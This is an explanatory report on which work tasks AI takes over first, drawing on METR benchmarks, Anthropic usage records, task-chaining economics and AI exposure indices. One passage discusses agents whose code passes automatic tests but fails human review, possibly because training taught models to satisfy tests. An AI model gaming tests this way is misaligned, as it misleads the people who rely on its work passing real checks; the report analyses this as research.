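Kwa and colleagues also gave models some real jobs from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The contractors often did not know the tools and had to ask what a particular program or statistical method was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the project. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half, and models failed it in all 30 attempts.

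This is some of the better benchmark evidence that memorised information helps AI. Newcomers spend part of their time on a task learning about the tools, and a model can skip that part. A scale based on newcomers' time therefore makes models look more capable than one based on the time of people who know the project. In Epoch AI's examples from everyday email, models again lack context. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job.

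In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend would give horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders because they lack context, that explains much of the gap and leaves a factor of about two to eight for messiness and everything else. The contractor figures come from only a handful of jobs, so this split is very uncertain.

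### Ease of checking as a rival explanation

Many people in the field would offer a simpler explanation, that AI automates tasks sooner when someone can check the finished work easily and reliably. On this view, the four learning features look important mainly because programming and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest, happen to have them as well as being easy to check.

When a model's outputs are easy to check, the checks can provide the score that reinforcement learning needs, and users can discard bad attempts. Easy checking overlaps with quick feedback, but quick feedback can be unreliable. For example, readers react immediately to a persuasive essay, but their reaction is a poor test of whether the essay is right.

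Progress in 2025 fits this explanation. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that models trained to reason improved most in domains where answers are easy to verify. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% in under a year, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, it rose from 5% to 25%. These improvements came largely without bigger training runs.

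Benchmarks favour work that is easy to check. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from benchmarks. If researchers measure progress only on tasks with answers they can check, they will miss any progress on other tasks.

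Scoring the same work in different ways avoids part of this problem. In follow-up research, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Code can pass its tests and still be badly organised, lack documentation or break something the tests do not cover. Because the task is the same, its similarity to the training text, the supply of demonstrations and the usefulness of memorised facts do not change. One would expect this drop if training had taught models to satisfy automatic tests, but any programmer who saw only the tests might neglect the same things.

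Checking by people is slow and inconsistent. When METR's staff scored solutions to jobs from its own software, the maintainers' scores correlated 88–91% with one another, and contractors' scores only 50–60%. A maintainer took 3.5 minutes on average to check an attempt. If a model tries a job once and a maintainer checks the result, redoing the job from the start if it is wrong, this saves time only when the check takes less time than the model's success rate multiplied by the time the maintainer would need to do the job.

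| Time for a maintainer to do the job | Success rate needed to save time |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% |
| 20 minutes | 18% |
| 235 minutes | 1.5% |

The table assumes that every check takes 3.5 minutes. METR found that easier jobs were quicker to check, so the first figure is too high and the last too low. If checking the longest job took half an hour, the model would need to succeed 13% of the time. Even so, it can make sense to give a model a long job that it usually fails and have a person do a short one, even if the model would usually get it right. This may partly explain why people still do so many ten-minute jobs.

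### Where familiarity and ease of checking come apart

Testing AI on familiar work that is hard to check, and on unfamiliar work that is easy to check, would help decide between the explanations.

Judging philosophical arguments is familiar work for AI models, because it consists entirely of reading and writing and philosophers have published a great deal of it. It also rewards wide knowledge, but it has no answer key. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse at it than people in METR's November tests. Models also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. That second result needs a comparison, because the staff might not find many evaluations designed by people useful either. Together, the results suggest that similarity to the training text and wide knowledge are not enough for good judgement.

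OpenAI's figures show the opposite pattern. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks between August and October, 58% of analysis and 43% of building research infrastructure. If ease of checking determined success, the order should have been reversed, because software can be tested automatically and a memo to colleagues can't. Familiarity explains the result better, but lower standards might too. A vague paragraph in a memo is easier to overlook than a program that crashes, and weak checking would then raise the measured success rate.

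AI seems to start badly on unfamiliar tasks that are easy to check, then improve quickly once developers work on them. In 2025, computer use lagged far behind programming but improved at about the same rate. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months.

One possible explanation for these cases is that familiarity determines how well a model does a task before anyone trains it for that task, and ease of checking determines how quickly it improves afterwards. The memo, the short computer job and the difficulty with philosophical arguments all fit this explanation well. Driving fits badly, because it improved slowly despite plentiful data and fairly obvious mistakes. The equal progress on messy and tidy tasks is consistent with the explanation, because METR scored both kinds automatically.

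Repeating the philosophy test with successive models could disprove this idea. If ease of checking determines how quickly AI improves at a task, scores for judging arguments should rise more slowly than scores for equally familiar work that has an answer key, such as spotting an invalid step in a logical proof. If the two rise together, progress on checkable work is carrying over to judgement, and the difficulty of checking would matter less to which tasks are automated first than many people now suppose.

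## Which tasks AI does in actual workplaces

Researchers choose the tasks in benchmarks, so economists study AI companies' usage records to find out which tasks people give to AI in practice. The most detailed public series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers the use of Claude.

### From conversations to tasks

Most usage studies sort conversations using the task list in O*NET, the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks each involves. The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat product, along with a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude matched each transcript to a task, so researchers did not have to read users' messages. The most common task in both samples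 was modifying software to correct errors.

Claude also classified how the user and the model worked together. The Index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little discussion or only passes back feedback until the result works, and as augmentation if the user is learning something, improving a draft with Claude, or asking for comments on their own work. Someone who has Claude translate a paragraph has automated that translation, but may still spend the day editing and sending translations. Translating also leaves Claude little to decide, so the Index scores autonomy separately, from 1 to 5.

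The transcripts do not show what happened to the work afterwards. A user may have thrown away a contract that Claude rated as successful. Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person. Appel and colleagues compared some of the ratings with human judgements and consider them roughly right but not exact.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applied a similar method to 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot from 2024. Each conversation was classified twice, once by what the user wanted to do and once by what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is teaching. Users mostly wanted to gather information or write something, and Copilot mostly provided information, wrote, taught and advised. Programming is far more common in Claude's records. The two products have different customers,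 so neither set of records is a neutral sample of what AI can do.

### What people bring to Claude

In February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, according to the March edition of the Index by Anthropic (2026). That is almost nine times these occupations' share of US employment, which is about 4%. Transport, food preparation and construction hardly appear. Davidson's four learning features would predict this order, but a chatbot can't lay bricks, so we would expect few conversations about construction tasks anyway.

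Management is a better test because managers already use Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to records of how they used Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other things. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and awareness of context. Experienced workers were especially likely to add building trust and managing people. AI's weakness at management could come from slow feedback or from the need for a person whom other people trust.

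Comparing tasks within one occupation also removes some of the differences between customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of scientists' sessions with Claude, only 1.2 times the 27.6% of working time that Anthropic estimated they spent on it. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the share was 48.1%. Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, so heavy use for data analysis does not mean that AI has taken over the most valuable part of the job.

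A task can be among the first that people bring to AI because it takes them a long time, even if AI often fails at it. In the November 2025 data, Claude rated 61% of software development conversations as successful, compared with 78% of those about everyday personal tasks. The software tasks would have taken a person 3.3 hours on average without AI, and the personal tasks 1.8 hours. Both kinds took about 15 minutes with Claude. If a failed attempt saves no time, a software request saves about 1.9 hours on average and a personal one about 1.2.

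### How much people delegate

The share of work that people delegate to AI has not risen steadily as models have improved. Automation made up 41% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November. On the API, it made up 77% of business use in the September 2025 edition and about three-quarters in November. It then fell sharply in the February 2026 API data, while augmentation rose slightly on Claude.ai.

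New product features and changes in who uses Claude could both affect these figures. Appel and colleagues also classified conversations with a newer model than in the previous edition, which can shift the results modestly. People who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less and worked with it more collaboratively than newer users did, so people do not necessarily delegate more as they learn what AI can do.

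How much people delegate to AI depends heavily on the product they use. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat product or in Cowork, its agent for general office work, but one instruction in Claude Code. How easily AI can learn to write a blog post cannot explain this difference, because the task is the same. Across all kinds of output, autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points.

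Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people still made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Tests can often show quickly whether code works, but it may take months to learn whether it was worth writing. We would expect this split if quick feedback makes tasks easier to automate, though people may also keep the decisions about what to do simply because the project is theirs.

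### Success on long tasks at work

In the API records, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The trend line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly with task length that the trend line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours.

The API success rate also declines gently with task length. It falls from 60% to 45% when tasks take at least five times as long, which nearly halves the odds of success. On METR's benchmark, just doubling task length lowers the odds by about as much.

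This is weak evidence that AI handles long tasks better at work than in tests, because users choose which tasks to give it. Suppose Claude can do 20 out of 100 five-hour jobs. If users recognise those 20 and try only five of the others, the recorded success rate will be 80%. Appel and colleagues point out that such selection could even hide progress, since people may give a better model harder versions of the same task.

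Conversation can also split one long job into many short ones with immediate feedback, as when a user corrects Claude after every paragraph. A curriculum or partial credit does much the same in training. People at work can therefore complete long tasks with a model that would fail if it worked alone. The API records contain only single exchanges, some from the middle of longer sessions, which may be why their overall success rate is 49%, compared with 67% for Claude.ai.

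### Why the neighbouring task matters

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that firms consider sequences of tasks when deciding what to automate, because each handover between a person and AI takes time. When AI does several steps in a row, which the economists call a chain, a person checks only the last one. Most other explanations of automation consider one task at a time.

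Their example is a data scientist who analyses data and then writes a report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analysis takes the person 10 minutes and the report 30. Checking an AI analysis takes 12 minutes, and checking an AI report 10. AI gets each step right 80% of the time, and the person has it start again whenever a check fails.

| Analysis | Report | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | By hand | 40 minutes |
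| By hand | AI, then checked | 22.5 minutes |
| AI, then checked | AI, then checked | 27.5 minutes |
| AI, not checked | AI, then checked | 15.6 minutes |

Taken alone, the analysis should stay with the person, because checking the AI's work takes longer than doing the analysis, even if the AI is perfect. But in a chain where AI also writes the report, AI should do the analysis, since the person can skip the 12-minute check and the only downside is a greater chance that the report will be wrong. If a client then insisted on a report written by a person, the person should do the analysis too, even though the analysis itself would be the same.

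With these numbers, the chain is worthwhile once AI gets the analysis right more than 56% of the time. Improving from 30% to 50% doesn't change how the firm works, but a small further improvement moves the whole step to AI. Demirer and colleagues suggest this is one reason productivity may respond little to better AI at first and then jump.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that checking the report takes equally long whoever did the analysis. A well-written report can hide a mistake in the data. If looking for such mistakes raised the final check from 10 minutes to 15, the chain would take 23.4 minutes, and it would be faster for the person to do the analysis.

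To test the theory, the economists combined O*NET tasks with ratings of what AI could do and records of what Claude did. O*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model order them. They also used descriptions of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order. In both sets of data, the tasks that AI did came in consecutive runs far more often than by chance.

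AI might do neighbouring steps because they resemble each other, so it is more useful to compare similar steps in different workflows. AI was more likely to do a step in the workflow where it also did the steps next to it. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did fewer of the suitable steps when they were scattered. The theory predicts this because five suitable steps in a row need only one check, while five that alternate with human work each need their own.

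These are correlations, and Demirer and colleagues did not observe firms building chains. Comparing similar steps holds a step's own features roughly constant, but if workers in an occupation like using AI, they would also use it more at every step. A similar effect could arise if Claude matched some conversations to a closely related task next to the correct one. The results did hold when the economists ordered the tasks in different ways.

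If they are right, Davidson's features are better at predicting which sequences of tasks AI takes over than which individual tasks. A firm might let AI find precedents, choose clauses and format a contract as long as a lawyer reads the final draft. Choosing clauses is hard to check by itself, but the firm might still leave it to AI because it comes between steps that AI can do. If the lawyer had to phone the client partway through, AI could no longer do all the steps in one run, and the lawyer might then choose the clauses during the call.

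### AI research as a test of the forecast

Davidson expected in 2023 that AI would automate AI research before most of the economy. Much of that research is programming, which has all the features on his list, and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own products.

O*NET is too coarse to measure how much of AI research AI has automated. Its closest occupation to AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes over 60 narrower tasks, such as catching problems during a training run, and rates how far AI has automated each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5 it needs little or no human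 involvement.

Anthropic uses this scale to track its own research. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, so Claude still worked under close direction for most of it. An earlier Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May.

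These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the automation levels. The code figure also overstates AI's share of the research, because it measures typing more than deciding what to build. The gap between 80% and 26% gives a rough idea of how much, although the figures are from different months.

The US Census Bureau's survey found that 22% of firms were using AI in July 2026. The survey counts a firm as a user even if it only used AI to draft one email. If AI led 26% of the work at each of those firms and none elsewhere, and all firms were the same size, it would lead about 6% of work overall. That is less than a quarter of Anthropic's figure, and the real share is probably much lower.

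So far the evidence favours Davidson's expectation, but the comparison is unfair in several ways. It compares one of the most enthusiastic users of AI with all firms, including restaurants and builders. Davidson's forecast was about work that AI could readily take over, and some of the 78% of firms not using AI could probably use it now. Programmers at other companies may delegate as much as AI researchers do. In that case the forecast would be right about programming but have little bearing on research.

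Comparing departments within Anthropic would be better, because they all have the same models. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that as agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person and also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, though people may adopt tools when they have more to do. Rating the sales and legal teams on Epoch AI's automation scale would show whether research is really more automated.

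Customer service may be another candidate for first place. In the API records, Claude did a high share of customer service representatives' tasks in automated workflows, much as Cotra guessed in 2020.

Automation at Anthropic has also created work. By August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff build tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers now emphasise judgement more and technical expertise less. Further progress in AI research may therefore depend on how much of the agents' work people can safely leave unread.

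### What else decides where AI is used

Who the customers are explains much of the pattern in AI use. Appel and colleagues found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person between US states. A state with few programmers will therefore seem from usage data to have little work suited to AI, whatever its other workers do.

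Price also affects how businesses use AI. A work conversation that builds an app uses at least 15 times as many tokens as one that produces a typical explanation. Businesses pay per token on the API, and they are choosier there than users are on Claude.ai about when to use Opus, Anthropic's more expensive class of model. For each extra $10 in a task's hourly wage, Opus's share of use rises by 2.8 percentage points on the API, compared with 1.5 on Claude.ai. Low-paid work may therefore get a weaker model, which would make it look harder to automate.

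The effect of regulation is harder to see in these records. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. Perhaps users ask only quick questions because a licensed pharmacist has to approve the prescription anyway, but it is equally possible that questions about drugs are just short. Usage records don't show whether AI does a task badly or the law reserves it for people.

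AI companies' training choices and their customers' usage reinforce each other. Programmers were early customers, so AI companies had good reason to improve their models at programming, which attracted more programmers. After several rounds of this, coding would dominate usage even if its original advantage had been small. AI companies now also buy training environments for other office work, so if usage for those tasks rises, the increase will partly reflect those purchases.

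Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts that this approach can automate whole jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress*, a December 2025 essay, he argued that jobs consist largely of small tasks specific to one workplace. One of his examples is a biologist who has to recognise a type of immune cell on slides prepared by her laboratory's own method. Image recognition is an old and well-understood problem, but nobody will build a separate training programme for each small task in one laboratory. In his view, people are valuable because they learn such tasks on the job.

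The four learning features leave out the cost of training, as the objection points out. A task might give instant feedback and be easy to demonstrate but still not be worth training a model on. The objection is weaker if models can learn a local task from instructions and a few examples. People use Claude for more than 3,000 different O*NET tasks, and the ten most common made up only 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February. Anthropic is unlikely to have built separate training for all the others.

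But a category as broad as correcting errors in software doesn't show which parts of the work depend on knowledge of a particular workplace, and the user may be supplying that knowledge. In the Claude Code sessions, Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. In some of the 13 rounds it takes to write a blog post, the user is probably explaining what the company sells and who will read the post. Models may not need special training for each small task if someone who already knows the job can explain it to them.

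## Ratings of tasks by experts and by language models

Ratings can cover every task, including those missing from usage records because people haven't yet tried giving them to AI. Researchers list the features that should make a task suitable for AI, have people or language models score thousands of O*NET tasks, and average the scores within each occupation to produce an exposure index. The index reflects what the raters believe about each task, so someone still has to check it against what AI goes on to do.

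### Suitability for machine learning

*What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) gave an influential early list of features that make a task suitable for machine learning. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected machine learning to suit tasks with large amounts of digital data and quick, clear feedback, but not tasks that need long chains of reasoning and wide background knowledge.

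The feedback criterion matches the first feature on Davidson's list and has held up best, since reinforcement learning depends on feedback. The data criterion resembles his point about recorded examples, but it has held up less well because a pretrained model can often start from instructions, whereas a developer in 2017 usually needed many examples of the task itself. The reasoning criterion has held up worst, because models now solve research-level mathematics problems and Davidson counts the need for many facts as an advantage for AI. The 2017 list has no criterion for resemblance to pretraining, because developers then mostly trained a separate model for each task.

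In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock turned the list into a rubric with 23 items, and crowd workers used it to rate O*NET work activities. A review of automation forecasts by Epoch AI, which covers research up to 2023, lists concierges, mechanical drafters, morticians and credit authorisers among the occupations that scored highest. Massage therapists, archaeologists, plasterers and public address announcers were among the lowest. Morticians may have scored well because an occupation can have a high average over 23 items even when one item rules out automating most of the job.

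Other indices from the same period ranked occupations very differently. Among the AI-focused measures that Epoch AI compared, the closest match to this rubric was an index by Felten and colleagues, which links progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities each occupation needs. Even so, the two shared only 8% of their variation.

### Exposure to language models

The most widely cited index comes from a team led by OpenAI researchers. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, did not ask raters why a task might suit AI. They asked whether access to a language model would cut the time a worker needs for it by at least half, without reducing quality. People rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, using three labels:

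- E0 means that a language model would not save that much time.
- E1 means that a language model would save that much time by itself.
- E2 means that it would do so only with additional software, such as a connection to a firm's customer records.

Three measures combine these labels. α is the share of tasks labelled E1, β is that share plus half the share labelled E2, and γ is the share labelled either E1 or E2. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1 and four are E2, then α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and γ is 0.6.

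*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that these figures describe what was technically feasible with the language models of early 2023, and that later users often omit the limitations stated in the original paper. Saving half the time on a task is also different from automating it, because the worker may still do the other half. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that β is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

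### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built a newer index, the RL Feasibility Index, which rates how easily a developer could build an environment in which a pretrained model would learn a task through reinforcement learning. It covers 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations. The main rater was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model.

The rater first decides whether the task needs a body. If it does, the task scores zero and the rating stops there. Of the tasks with a valid score, 43.9% fail this gate. The rater gives each remaining task a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and a formula turns the mean into an index from 0 to 100:

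Index = (mean score − 1) / 9 × 100

The table applies the rubric to fixing a bug that has tests and to drafting a contract. The scores are illustrative guesses, not ratings from the index.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Fixing a bug | Drafting a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 9 | 4 |
| Simulability | Software can cheaply reproduce the setting | 9 | 5 |
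| Observability | The relevant information is in digital form | 8 | 5 |
| Variability | Cases are alike and need little breadth of expertise | 5 | 4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5 | 5 |
| Feedback | Signals are frequent, immediate and specific | 9 | 3 |
| Tool access | The model can work through text or code | 10 | 9 |
| Output | The product can be graded by itself | 10 | 9 |
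| Mean | | 8.125 | 5.5 |
| Index | | 79 | 50 |

Folding laundry scores zero despite its quick feedback, because it fails the gate.

The rater also considers the occupation. Drafting correspondence gets a different score for a legal secretary, whose letters follow templates, than for a chief executive, whose letters may have serious consequences.

The formula weights all dimensions equally, which is a weakness. One point on one dimension changes the index by only 1.4, so lowering the contract's feedback score from 3 to the minimum of 1 would reduce its index from 50 to 47. A task with a 1 for verification and a 10 for everything else would score 87.5, higher than any occupation's average, even though a developer who cannot tell good attempts from bad ones cannot know which ones to reward. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink chose equal weights to avoid an arbitrary ranking of the dimensions,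 whose importance may differ between tasks.

The index tests Davidson's list only indirectly. Quick feedback is the only one of his four learning features that raises a task's score. Raters assume the model already has broad knowledge of language, code and the world, so a task's resemblance to pretraining hardly affects its score, and no dimension measures the supply of demonstrations. Tasks that need broad expertise score lower, whereas Davidson expected the need for wide knowledge to favour AI.

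The dimensions are also hard to tell apart. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the eight scores, so tasks that score well on one dimension tend to score well on most of the others. Tasks with quick feedback may really tend to be easy to check as well. But the same model gives all eight scores in one response, so a favourable overall judgement of a task could raise them all.

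Clerical jobs come out on top:

| Highest occupations | Index |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 75.5 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Order clerks | 74.3 |
| Statistical assistants | 72.0 |

Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeepers, have the lowest score, zero. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average score (56.1) and construction has the lowest (7.6).

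### Power plant operators and chief executives

The RL index adds more to Eloundou and colleagues' work than its correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's β scores suggests. At that correlation, each index explains about 83% of the variation in the other. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks and averaged both indices over the remaining 10,011 matched tasks, the correlation fell to 0.379, and the share of variation explained fell to about 14%.

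Most of the original agreement was therefore about which jobs require physical work. Dishwashers score near zero on both indices and payroll clerks score high on both, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if the indices agree on little else.

Power plant operators rank high on RL feasibility and low on β. They watch instruments and choose from a limited set of actions. Software can simulate a plant, and the readings soon show whether an action worked. But the job involves little text, so a language model would save an operator little time.

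Chief executives read and write a great deal, and a model could speed up much of that work. But nobody can faithfully simulate a company and its market, and the results of a decision may take years to appear. Executives have the lowest average RL score of any seniority level, 34.2, compared with 42.9 for mid-level staff.

In Davidson's terms, the operator's work gives quick feedback but doesn't much resemble pretraining. The reverse is true of the executive's work. Comparing how fast AI improves at the two kinds of work could help to separate the effects of these two features. Actual adoption would be a worse guide, because a power company will demand very high reliability before it lets AI run a plant, even if a model quickly learns to do so in simulation.

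The correlation also fell because β is the average of α and γ, and γ hardly varies once the physical tasks are removed. Of the 847 remaining occupations, 294 have the maximum γ of 1, and the median is 0.91. A measure with so little variation is unlikely to correlate strongly with other measures.

| Eloundou measure | Correlation with the RL index, all tasks | Without physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
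| α (GPT-4) | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| β (GPT-4) | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| γ (GPT-4) | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| β (human raters) | 0.854 | −0.102 |

The correlation with α barely changes, so what a language model can do unaided is still moderately related to what reinforcement learning could teach it. The last row is harder to dismiss, because with human ratings the relationship disappears. But some manual occupations have only one or two office tasks left after the cut, so their averages are noisy.

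The disagreement also affects fewer workers than the fall suggests. With all tasks included, only 96 of 888 occupations are above the median on one index and below it on the other. They account for 8.7% of the 94 million jobs in a database of professional profiles from October 2022.

### How far raters agree

The choice of rater can matter as much as the choice of rubric. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and they agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels. Their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

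Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two models each assigned three labels at random, giving one label to half the tasks and each of the others to a quarter, they would agree on 37.5% of tasks. Models can differ greatly on a single occupation. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%.

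The RL index looks much more stable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their ratings with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the new occupation scores correlated with the originals at 0.971 and 0.965. For individual tasks, the correlations between models ranged from 0.868 to 0.898.

These figures are not directly comparable with Yin and colleagues' percentages. If one model expects AI to save 45% of the time on a task and another expects 55%, they nearly agree, but they give the task different labels because the threshold is 50%. A correlation is also unaffected by one model scoring everything higher than another, as GLM-5.3 tended to do.

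The physical gate also raises the correlations, because the three models agreed on it for about 94% to 95% of tasks. Suppose two models always agreed on which tasks passed, and gave those tasks unrelated scores with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 17. With 43.9% of tasks at zero, their scores would still correlate at about 0.79. The high correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the models agree on which office tasks AI can learn.

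Both findings fit the results of *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models rated 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of British occupations. Any two models ranked the work fairly similarly, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating. An index like this is therefore more reliable for comparing jobs' exposure than for counting how many jobs are highly exposed.

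The evidence conflicts on whether models agree more when they come from the same company. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), two Claude models' scores for 114 tasks correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.41 and 0.31 with an OpenAI model's scores. Henseke and colleagues found that switching between versions of one company's model changed the ratings as much as switching companies did.

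Agreement also depends on what the models are rating. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated the content of Chinese job advertisements. The reliability of a single model was 0.92 for whether work needs manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models, and 0.57 for how far AI and people complement each other. The models agreed most about manual skill, which takes the least knowledge of AI to judge.

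### Why agreement is not accuracy

Averaging several raters removes much of the random disagreement. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of n raters has a reliability of:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Henseke and colleagues found a reliability of 0.75 for a single model. For nine models, the formula gives 6.75 / 7, or 0.96, which is what they report.

The average may still be wrong. Henseke and colleagues divide a rating into the true exposure, an error common to all raters, an error specific to one model or family of models, and random noise. Adding raters reduces the last two but not the common error. If every model was trained on the same confident articles about AI replacing lawyers, all nine may overrate legal work, and their agreement will make the ratings seem more reliable than they are.

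Yin and colleagues, quoted in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, raise the related objection that the method is "circular" because it uses the technology under study as the measuring instrument. They recommend reporting results from several models.

Human ratings are an independent check on a language model's ratings, but they are not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 and the human raters in Eloundou and colleagues' study agreed on 66% of work activities. For medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, GPT-4's labels give an exposure score (β) of 0.87, while the human labels give 0.23. Only a comparison with AI's actual effect on the work could show which rating was more accurate.

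### Whether the ratings predicted anything

A fair test needs scores that raters set before the outcome was known. The 2018 rubric's scores meet that condition, but they did rather badly. Epoch AI compared several indices with early studies of AI in customer support, software engineering, translation and management consulting. In one study, an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 14%. In another, programmers with an AI assistant finished a small web server 55% faster. These occupations had generally scored low on the 2018 rubric, but all of them had scored high on the index by Felten and colleagues.

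This result is a problem for predicting automation from a list of features, because the rubric was such a list and the more successful index was not. The features may have been right but too hard for crowd workers to judge, or averaging 23 items may have obscured the few that mattered. The test was also lenient towards high scores, because researchers tend to study occupations where they expect AI to help. An index that rated every office job highly would have passed. Eloundou and colleagues' scores also pass, but they date from after GPT-4's release, so they were much less of a prediction.

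Occupation scores also don't show differences between tasks within a job. In the consulting study, AI made consultants 25% faster at developing product ideas and raised the quality of their work by over 40%. On a business problem that combined figures with interviews, AI lowered the rate of correct answers by 19%. The researchers had chosen that problem because AI could not easily solve it.

The evidence from hiring is mixed. A 2020 study by Acemoglu and colleagues found that firms with more exposed work advertised more AI jobs and fewer exposed jobs. This held for three indices, though less robustly for the 2018 rubric. Other studies used O*NET's ratings of how automated each job is. Occupations with high exposure scores had become more automated, but the scores had no additional predictive value once researchers accounted for ordinary features of the job, such as whether machinery sets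 the pace.

Later tests have two further problems. The first is timing. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay gap between British occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure narrowed by about 2% after 2022. The gap narrowed under all nine models' ratings, but it had started to narrow before ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

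The second problem is that people can often do exposed jobs from home. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, exposure correlated with suitability for remote work at 0.54. Henseke and colleagues found that new vacancies in Britain fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of their nine raters' scores they used. When they allowed remote-capable jobs to follow their own trend, the scores from seven raters showed a significant increase instead, and those from the other two showed a small decrease. They also cite Lambert and Schindler, who attribute a decline in hiring of young workers to remote work rather than AI.

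The choice of rater can even change whether an estimated effect is positive or negative. With the same data and method, Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on local labour markets and found a significant negative effect using one model's scores and an insignificant positive effect using another's.

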